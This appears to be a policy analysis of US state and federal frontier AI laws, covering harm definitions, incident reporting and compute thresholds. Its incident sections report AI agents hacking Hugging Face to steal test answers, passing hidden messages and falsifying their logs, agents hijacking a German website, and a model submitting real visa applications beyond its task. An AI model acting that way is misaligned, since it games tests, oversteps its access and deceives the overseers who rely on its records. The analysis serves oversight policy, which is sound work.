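In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft. It uses the states' casualty and damage figures and much the same list of conduct. Unlike the state laws, it does not require the harm to arise from a single incident, a difference that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also points out. A long series of separate frauds by an unsupervised model would thus meet the definition if the losses passed $1 billion. The draft is stricter about causation, because the harm must come "as a result of" the model's conduct, whereas the states require only a material contribution.

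For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 most. General laws would still apply, as would laws about how companies offer or use AI after its release, though many state laws don't clearly separate development from use. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports, citing Trahan's office, that the draft would also override California's training data disclosure law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock argues that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that overriding so much state law made it "net-negative as written".

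Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier AI provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). The definition in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is closer to the states' definition than the June version was, since it restores the single-incident condition and "materially contribute". It differs from the state definition in two ways. Help with a weapon has to be "not publicly available" but need not be expert-level, and the list of weapons includes a "cyber weapon". Adding cyber weapons could close much of the gap in coverage of human hackers who use a model, although the bill doesn't define the term.

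The federal bill also attaches more serious consequences to the definition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this would include any catastrophic risk that exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. The largest developers would have to hire licensed evaluators to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for probability and magnitude. A model whose pathogen risk amounts to ten expected deaths might therefore pass if its medical uses would save a hundred lives.

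The FRONTIER Act would override fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but the override would have no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether existing duties count as "new", but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive because it falls outside these areas.

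This bill's definition of harm would also affect how much power states keep. Its limits on state transparency and audit rules apply to catastrophic risks, so a state could probably still require developers to disclose, for example, how they prevent election manipulation. Adding election manipulation to the federal definition would remove that power, much as widening SB 53's definition would limit California's cities and counties.

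Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated a draft bill in Congress in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the account of Politico, which obtained a copy. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. According to that account, the bill's list of causes omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, theft and extortion by an unsupervised model.

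According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft would override the same three state laws as the FRONTIER Act. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To suspend one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim objects that with state laws gone and no federal power to set standards, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

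Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also explained that the draft omitted some measures the company would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises his statement.

### One cyberattack under nine definitions

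Suppose a frontier model attacks a hospital network with no human supervising it. The hospitals close for a week, 70 patients die, and the attack destroys $600 million of equipment and data. The table shows whether a foreseeable and material risk of this attack would fall within each definition. The last column shows the result if human hackers direct the model throughout.

| Definition | How it defines the harm | Model acts alone | Hackers direct the model |
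|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (June 2024) | Count, causes and a catch-all | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 (July 2025 draft) | Count and capability | No | No |
| Original RAISE Act | Count and causes | No | No |
| Enacted state laws | Count and causes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Capability and broad effects | Probably | Probably |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Broad effects | No | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Count and causes | Yes | No |
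| FRONTIER Act | Count and causes | Yes | Perhaps, as help with a cyber weapon |
| Anthropic's draft | Count and causes | Yes, if imminent | Apparently, if imminent |

SB 1047 covers the attack because of its cost, however "mass casualties" is interpreted. The enacted laws cover it because of the deaths, since its $600 million cost is well below their $1 billion threshold. The July draft of SB 53 and the original RAISE Act do not cover it because both the casualties and the cost are too low. If another 30 patients had suffered serious injuries, bringing the total to exactly 100 casualties, the original RAISE Act would have covered the unsupervised attack because it required at least 100. The SB 53 draft still would not have, because it required more than 100.

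The last column shows that the causes a definition covers can matter more than whether its threshold is 50 or 100. If the hackers' attack killed 7,000 people instead of 70, the enacted state laws and the Great American AI Act draft would still exclude it. The July draft of SB 53 would include it, because that draft counted assisting in a cyberattack as a dangerous capability.

It would also be difficult to establish that the attack killed 70 people. When a hospital closes, some patients die who would have survived with prompt treatment, but others would have died anyway. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on US hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. They inferred this from differences in death rates, and their range includes numbers both below and above 50. A developer predicting how many people a future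 attack would kill would face much greater uncertainty. The EU's definition avoids this problem only because it has no numerical threshold.

### Whether 50 deaths is a catastrophe

California's threshold of 50 deaths may seem too low to call catastrophic, since more than 100 people die on US roads on an average day. Researchers who study global catastrophes use the word for much larger losses. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10,000 deaths would not be enough for a global catastrophe, while 10 million, or 200,000 times California's threshold, would. Using one word for both scales could lead readers to mistake a serious accident for a threat to civilisation, or to underestimate an engineered pandemic.

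The usual reply is that the requirements attached to the label "catastrophic" matter more than the label itself. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which is a modest requirement when more than 50 lives are at stake. A low threshold also covers larger disasters, and the same safeguards often apply to both. If a model can help someone release a pathogen, there is no set limit on how many people the pathogen will kill. Raising the threshold to 10,000 would mostly give developers another point to dispute.

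This reply seems right for disclosure laws. But if a framework puts a cyberattack that kills 51 people in the same category as a pandemic that kills a million, it may not show which the company takes more seriously. A second tier for much larger disasters would help.

A death threshold that is reasonable for deciding what a company must disclose may be too high for deciding when a government or anyone else may stop the company. Critics of Anthropic's draft thought its threshold of 50 deaths was too high, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports their argument that it lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Mark Neely, a consultant, replies in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that a threshold for blocking a release does not declare smaller harms acceptable. That is true, since other laws would still apply to those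 harms. However, if the draft would prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, a government that expected 40 deaths might have fewer ways to act in time.

### Harms to elections, rights and institutions

None of the state or federal definitions based on deaths and property would cover a model that changes the result of a national election by sending millions of voters personal messages containing false claims about a candidate. Nor would they cover a small group of officials using AI to take control of a government without violence. SB 1047's catch-all would probably not have covered either case, because it was limited to harms to public safety and security. The EU's definition covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess manipulation specifically.

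Defenders of the American approach might reply that deaths and property losses can be counted, whereas people disagree about whether a message was manipulative and whether it changed anyone's vote. A law that defined election manipulation as a catastrophic risk could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free speech grounds. However, a duty to describe safeguards is much less restrictive than a ban on content.

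These are good reasons not to put elections under the casualty and damage thresholds, but weaker reasons to leave elections out of the law altogether. Legislators could require developers to describe how they test for large-scale manipulation without defining how much manipulation counts as a catastrophe. The EU's code does roughly this, but it leaves developers and regulators to argue about when the risk is large enough to matter.

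## Which events count as critical safety incidents

A frontier developer has to assess catastrophic risks in advance and report critical safety incidents after they happen. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of incident. New York's amended act has the same four, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

| Kind of incident | Must someone die or suffer bodily injury? | Does it depend on "catastrophic risk"? |
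|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or copying of them | Yes | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, property loss can be enough | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No | Yes |

Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one person, but not if it only damages property. If thieves copy a model's weights and use them in ransomware attacks that cost the victims $900 million, the developer doesn't have to report it unless someone is hurt. But the developer does have to report it if a model stops obeying its operator while running a warehouse robot and the robot breaks a worker's wrist.

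Officials are unlikely to learn much from reports in the category for catastrophes. On the natural reading, a catastrophic risk has "materialised" only when the full harm has occurred, such as 51 casualties from an unsupervised cyberattack. The state would learn of those casualties without a company's report, although it might need the report to learn that an AI model was involved.

That leaves deception as the only category that can include a warning sign before any harm. The model must deceive its developer, so deceiving a customer or another company doesn't count. The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so developers don't have to report every test that successfully elicits deception. Finally, it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Legislators did not specify what the increase is relative to, and they left "material"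 undefined here too.

SB 53's whistleblower rules define "critical safety incident" separately, and their definition includes unauthorised access to model weights that results only in property damage. An employee whose job is to prevent such access can therefore qualify for protection, even though the company does not have to report it.

California legislators made most of the definition depend on actual harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists, among the changes made to satisfy opponents, limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". This went against the advice of California's Working Group, which had recommended tracking near misses as well as real failures, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. New York's original bill was closer to that advice because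 it required reports of hacking with only a potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York legislators dropped that requirement in March 2026, when they adopted California's terms.

### Reporting deadlines

California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York will allow 72 hours once its act takes effect. Illinois's act also requires incident reports.

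The date on which a reporting period starts may matter more than its length. "Discovering" an incident could mean noticing the event or realising that it meets the definition. Suppose a company sees strange entries in a model's logs on 1 May, and works out on 1 July that the model was hiding its activity in a way that qualifies. California's deadline would be 16 May on the first reading and 16 July on the second. This two-month difference is much larger than the 12 days between California's deadline and New York's.

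California also requires developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses "an imminent risk of death ...". This rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, which limits its use as an early warning. If someone steals a model's weights and appears to be preparing an attack with them, the theft is not yet an incident because nobody has been hurt. The rule is therefore mainly useful when harm has begun and may get worse, or when a model's deception counts as an incident even though nobody has been injured.

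In a short report, the developer gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers and members of the public can file reports through an online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though Cal OES may pass them to other state agencies, the Legislature or the federal government.

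### The Hugging Face incident

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally accessed the internet without authorisation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. They also left one another hidden messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. There were no reported deaths or injuries.

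Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four categories. The agents broke into another company's servers but did not steal the weights of an OpenAI model. The damage was far from catastrophic. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

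It is less clear whether the incident fits the deception category. Falsifying logs and hiding messages look like deceptive techniques that subvert a developer's monitoring. Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation, but the statute exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and the agents' test was designed to measure cybersecurity skill.

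The argument for a report is weakest on the last condition, which requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could point out that the agents were trying to get test answers and were nowhere near killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. One could reply that hundreds of agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack while concealing it from their developer, and that the definition of catastrophic risk includes this kind of conduct. On balance, there was a reasonable case that SB 53 required a report, but the definition is not working well if it leaves this in doubt for one of the most serious known incidents of its kind.

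Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, since SB 1047 counted a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested as a safety incident, even if no one was hurt. But the bill also required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

A report would have given the state little information. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It let them examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. A "short and plain statement" to the Office of Emergency Services would not have settled what happened outside those dates or how well the safeguards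 had worked, and SB 53 does not require an independent investigation after an incident.

OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities of the incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. Officials in California, the company's home state, did not think it had to report the incident there. Kara notes that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation either.

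Other incidents in 2026 also fell outside SB 53, according to Mission Local. Models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of the hijacking only when Reuters reported it in September.

### Anthropic's unintended visa applications

The events that Anthropic disclosed in October were much less serious. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the best-known one. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself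 reported this to the federal government, along with several other unintended actions.

SB 53 did not require a report, and the definition is easier to apply here. Nobody was hurt, no weights were stolen, and the harm was at most some wasted time. Nothing in Hoefer's account suggests the model was deceiving Anthropic. It is also debatable whether this was a loss of control, since the model was doing roughly the task it had been given, but in the wrong place, and a new employee might have made the same mistake.

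California does not require developers to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however serious the incidents are, but it encourages them to do so.

Most people would want a reporting law to treat these two cases differently. But SB 53 does not require a report of the visa applications or, as the state reads the law, of the Hugging Face attack.

### The executive order and the November report

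OpenAI was among the first to ask for changes. In August it argued that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its change of position is some evidence that wider duties are workable for large companies, but weaker evidence that they are workable for smaller frontier developers, which also have to report incidents but have fewer people to do it.

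Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order cites agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". It gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law, in consultation with national experts and the Office of Emergency Services. One change was an updated definition of critical safety incidents "to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, covering recently reported incidents". The others were independent auditors based inside the largest developers, independent checks on those developers' safety documents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

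The instruction on incidents is unusual because it specifies cases that the new definition must cover. This is a sensible minimum, since a definition that still missed the Hugging Face attack would be hard to defend. But drafters who work backwards from known cases may fit the definition too closely to last summer's incidents and miss new kinds. The order also came before Anthropic's October disclosure, so it was not written with the visa applications in mind.

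The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, with Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes a recommendation to "expand safety incident reporting". It does not provide a new definition or specify which events to add, and those details will determine most of the effect. The announcement also includes a requirement for verified plans to contain and shut down models, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If reports could lead to a shutdown order, companies would have more reason to contest whether an event counts.

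Only the Legislature can amend the definition, so neither the order nor the report changes the law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

All of this happened outside California's annual review. The Department of Technology's first assessment, due by 1 January 2027, is only required to cover the three scope definitions, which don't include "critical safety incident". Without the order, no state agency would have had a duty to check whether the incident definition was working.

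Officials can also seek information by subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026)) and then sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). A subpoena can get far more information than a short statement, but officials must first know about the incident.

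The federal government may set up its own system for reporting incidents. Hoefer reports that a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. If the federal requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's, SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with them instead.

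### Near misses and trivial reports

The case for a wider definition is that people can learn from accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. The US government then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA still runs.

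Near misses matter even more when there are few disasters to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. Under that definition, the Hugging Face attack counts as actual harm rather than a near miss, because another company was hacked. SB 53's definition excludes most near misses and much actual harm.

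SB 53's purpose also favours a wider definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. If the law made companies pay for every incident, it would need a narrow definition to be fair, but it asks for a confidential statement, so the definition can be wider.

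A very narrow definition also makes a lack of reported incidents hard to interpret. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If a summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether models behaved well, companies failed to report, or the definition excluded what happened. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

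The main argument against a wide definition is that it would produce too many reports. Almost any mistake could have caused harm in some circumstances, so a duty to report everything that "could have" might have no clear limit. If one company's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and slightly exceeded their instructions in one task out of 100,000, the company would have to file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. At ten minutes each, reading that one company's reports would take about 6,000 hours, the work of roughly three full-time staff, and New York's AI office hired its first full-time employee only in September.

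Penalties would make this worse. If a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report but faces no penalty for reporting too much, its lawyers will tell it to report whenever in doubt. Something similar has happened in banking. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and an important report is easy to miss among so many. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the present threshold on similar grounds, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

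Wider duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident. Kara's brief recommends testing "safe harbors", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's definition already covers these stages in principle, apart from tests designed to elicit deception. The larger obstacle to reporting in California is that an incident must involve injury or catastrophic risk to count.

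Voluntary sharing could also address the volume problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from informal briefings, in which a developer might tell an agency about a new threat or early test results. These briefings suit findings too uncertain to report as incidents, but they are not a substitute for mandatory reports of serious events, as the months of silence about the German website show.

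The objections about volume are good reasons not to require reports of every near miss, but they don't justify waiting for an injury. Legislators could define incidents by what the model did. A developer might have to report promptly whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, or falsifies records that the developer uses to monitor it, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The developer could cover lesser events in a periodic summary, much as large developers already summarise their assessments of risk from internal use. The Hugging Face attack would require a prompt report, while the visa applications would probably go in the summary, because the form was open to the public. This definition would need some judgement about what counts as unauthorised, but a company could usually apply it within days, without estimating whether 50 people might have died.

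## Which models and developers the laws cover

A company has to report incidents or publish a framework only if the law covers it and its models. The term "frontier AI" still has no agreed definition, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). Companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul took it to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but a developer cannot apply that definition without knowing how good its rivals' models are. The state laws instead use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which a developer can check against its own records.

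### Estimating training compute

A rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

- A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the states' threshold.
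- A model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. This is well below the states' threshold but above 10^25, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. Two models might each have a trillion parameters, but one might use all of them for each token and the other only a tenth. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so one model can be above the threshold and the other below it.

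The formula is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from. Suppose the second model generates 110 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trains it on all of them. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes six. Counting both brings the model's total to about 1.06 × 10^26, but counting only the training brings it to 8.4 × 10^25, below the threshold. California's definition includes computing for "reinforcement learning" without separating the two steps, which suggests that both count. Outsiders could rarely check the total, because developers publish little about the compute they use for reinforcement learning.

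### Falling compute requirements

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Better algorithms explain part of this, and better training data may explain more.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how fast this happens, 0.92 log points a year, by pooling four earlier estimates. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, or 6.3 over two years. An ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2026 would take about 1.6 × 10^25 in late 2028. A developer using 2028 methods could then build the smaller model in the example above with roughly the ability the larger one has now, without coming under any of the three state laws.

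The figure is quite uncertain. Tadepalli's main source estimates the compute needed to run a model, not to train it, from the prices of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. The other three sources concern training. Tadepalli's range for the annual rate is 0.42 to 2.02 log points, so the two-year factor could be anything from 2.3 to 57.

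Other estimates differ even more. The Reason Foundation uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach each level of ability.

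| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years for an ability that now takes 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The estimates disagree partly because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can measure a long trend. Epoch AI notes that fitting lines to a handful of models has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a rate of 30,000 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method, found a median of about ten times a year, with a range from two to 400, and called the method "quite unreliable".

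They also measure different things. MIRI's measure is arguably the most relevant to a legal threshold, since one efficient developer below the threshold is enough to create a gap in coverage. But it depends on the most extreme models in the data, so it is also the most likely to be wrong if the compute estimate for a single model is wrong.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute required for training falls by almost two-thirds in two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. If efficiency improved until one consumer graphics chip could train such a model, no compute threshold would work.

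There is some reason to doubt that things will go that far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size and training data. The transformer's benefit grew with the amount of compute. At very small scales, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. Someone with a single chip would therefore gain much less than the headline rates suggest. This offers little reassurance about a developer working at 10^25 operations, a very large scale by historical standards. The experiments also stopped at 10^18 operations, so applying their results to frontier models requires extrapolation.

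### Distillation and inference

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In an early example described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the student would take only 6 × 10^24 and fall below both the states' threshold and the EU's. A student of a modern frontier model might well lose more of its teacher's ability than DistilBERT did, but it could still be dangerous without keeping all of it.

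California counts the compute used for a model's original training and any later modifications, but a student is arguably a new model rather than a modified teacher. On that reading, a company that trains a covered teacher would still be a frontier developer, but the student would not be a frontier model. The company could therefore release the student without a transparency report, and the state's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover it. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) suggests counting the teacher's compute towards the student's total. This would work well when one company trains both models. It would be much harder to apply when the student's developer has only collected answers from a rival's chatbot, because that developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

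The laws also leave out inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. A model that succeeds at a difficult step in 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50). If the user can tell which attempt worked, repeated attempts make an unreliable model fairly reliable with no further training. Letting a model reason for longer, or giving it documents to search, can have a similar effect. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

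*Beyond Training* also cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold: using inference heavily, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a trained model and continuing its training. California's cumulative count addresses some of these methods because it includes the earlier training of a model that someone later modifies, but it does not cover inference.

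Training compute still matters. *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) points out that for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute tends to perform better. A company could also apply the same inference techniques to its largest model. Inference mainly weakens the assumption that a model just below the threshold is safe to ignore.

### More models above the threshold

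Larger budgets are pushing more models above the threshold, even though efficiency gains let some capable models stay below it. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) still put the number at a handful in July 2026, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At that rate, the number would nearly double each year between 2027 and 2030.

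The growth in spending makes these forecasts plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this presumably pays for serving customers rather than training. Still, a company whose largest model took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train would pass 10^26 in about 19 months if it tripled its training compute every year.

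Training a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations is also getting cheaper. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would need about 28 million hours to reach it. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $56 million, or $14 million by 2030 if prices halved every two years. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, but by 2030 many ordinary companies could afford to train such a model, even if it were far behind the leading ones.

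### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

To keep covering a given level of ability, legislators have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but to cover only the few most advanced models, they have to raise it as budgets grow.

California's law leans towards the second aim. The text on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs the department to recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This has the same problem as the EU's definition of systemic risk, because a dangerous model doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out. Society may have improved its defences by then, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but nothing guarantees this.

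Arnold and Bernardo warn that a fixed compute threshold can cover models that pose little risk while missing dangerous ones. Suppose that in 2029 an insurance company uses outdated methods and 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model that handles claims well but is years behind the frontier. A specialist laboratory uses 3 × 10^25 operations to build a model that gives expert help with pathogens. Only the insurer would have to publish a report about its model, because the laboratory's model falls below the threshold.

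Missing the laboratory is a more serious mistake than covering the insurer. Under SB 53, the insurer would mostly have to write documents, and an honest assessment of a mediocre model could be short. If the law misses the laboratory, the state may not learn about a dangerous model until someone misuses it. This is a good reason to set the threshold in a disclosure law too low rather than too high.

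A law could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* notes that linking thresholds to the largest runs may keep the number of covered models manageable. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and if the largest run later reached 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27 without a new law. But a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used to tell whether it was covered. The rule would also stop covering models because another developer had trained a larger one, even if they were still dangerous.

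### Open-weight models close to the frontier

The case for watching models behind the frontier depends partly on how far behind they are. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best open-weight model in early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed model by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These delays are short, and a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

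Such a short gap doesn't prove that these models fall below the threshold. If a leading model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, three months of efficiency gains would reduce the compute needed to match it to about 4 × 10^26 at Tadepalli's rate, or 2.8 × 10^26 at Epoch AI's, both above the 10^26 threshold. A developer that matched the leader that soon with less than 10^26 operations would probably have used distillation or another shortcut, or have been unusually efficient.

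Some widely used open-weight models have fallen below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that it would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably bring more such models under the law. But no definition can solve the problem of enforcing the law against a developer with no American offices.

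### Companies that adapt another company's model

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes. It is unclear whether fine-tuning a large enough model makes a company a frontier developer, because two of California's definitions count compute differently.

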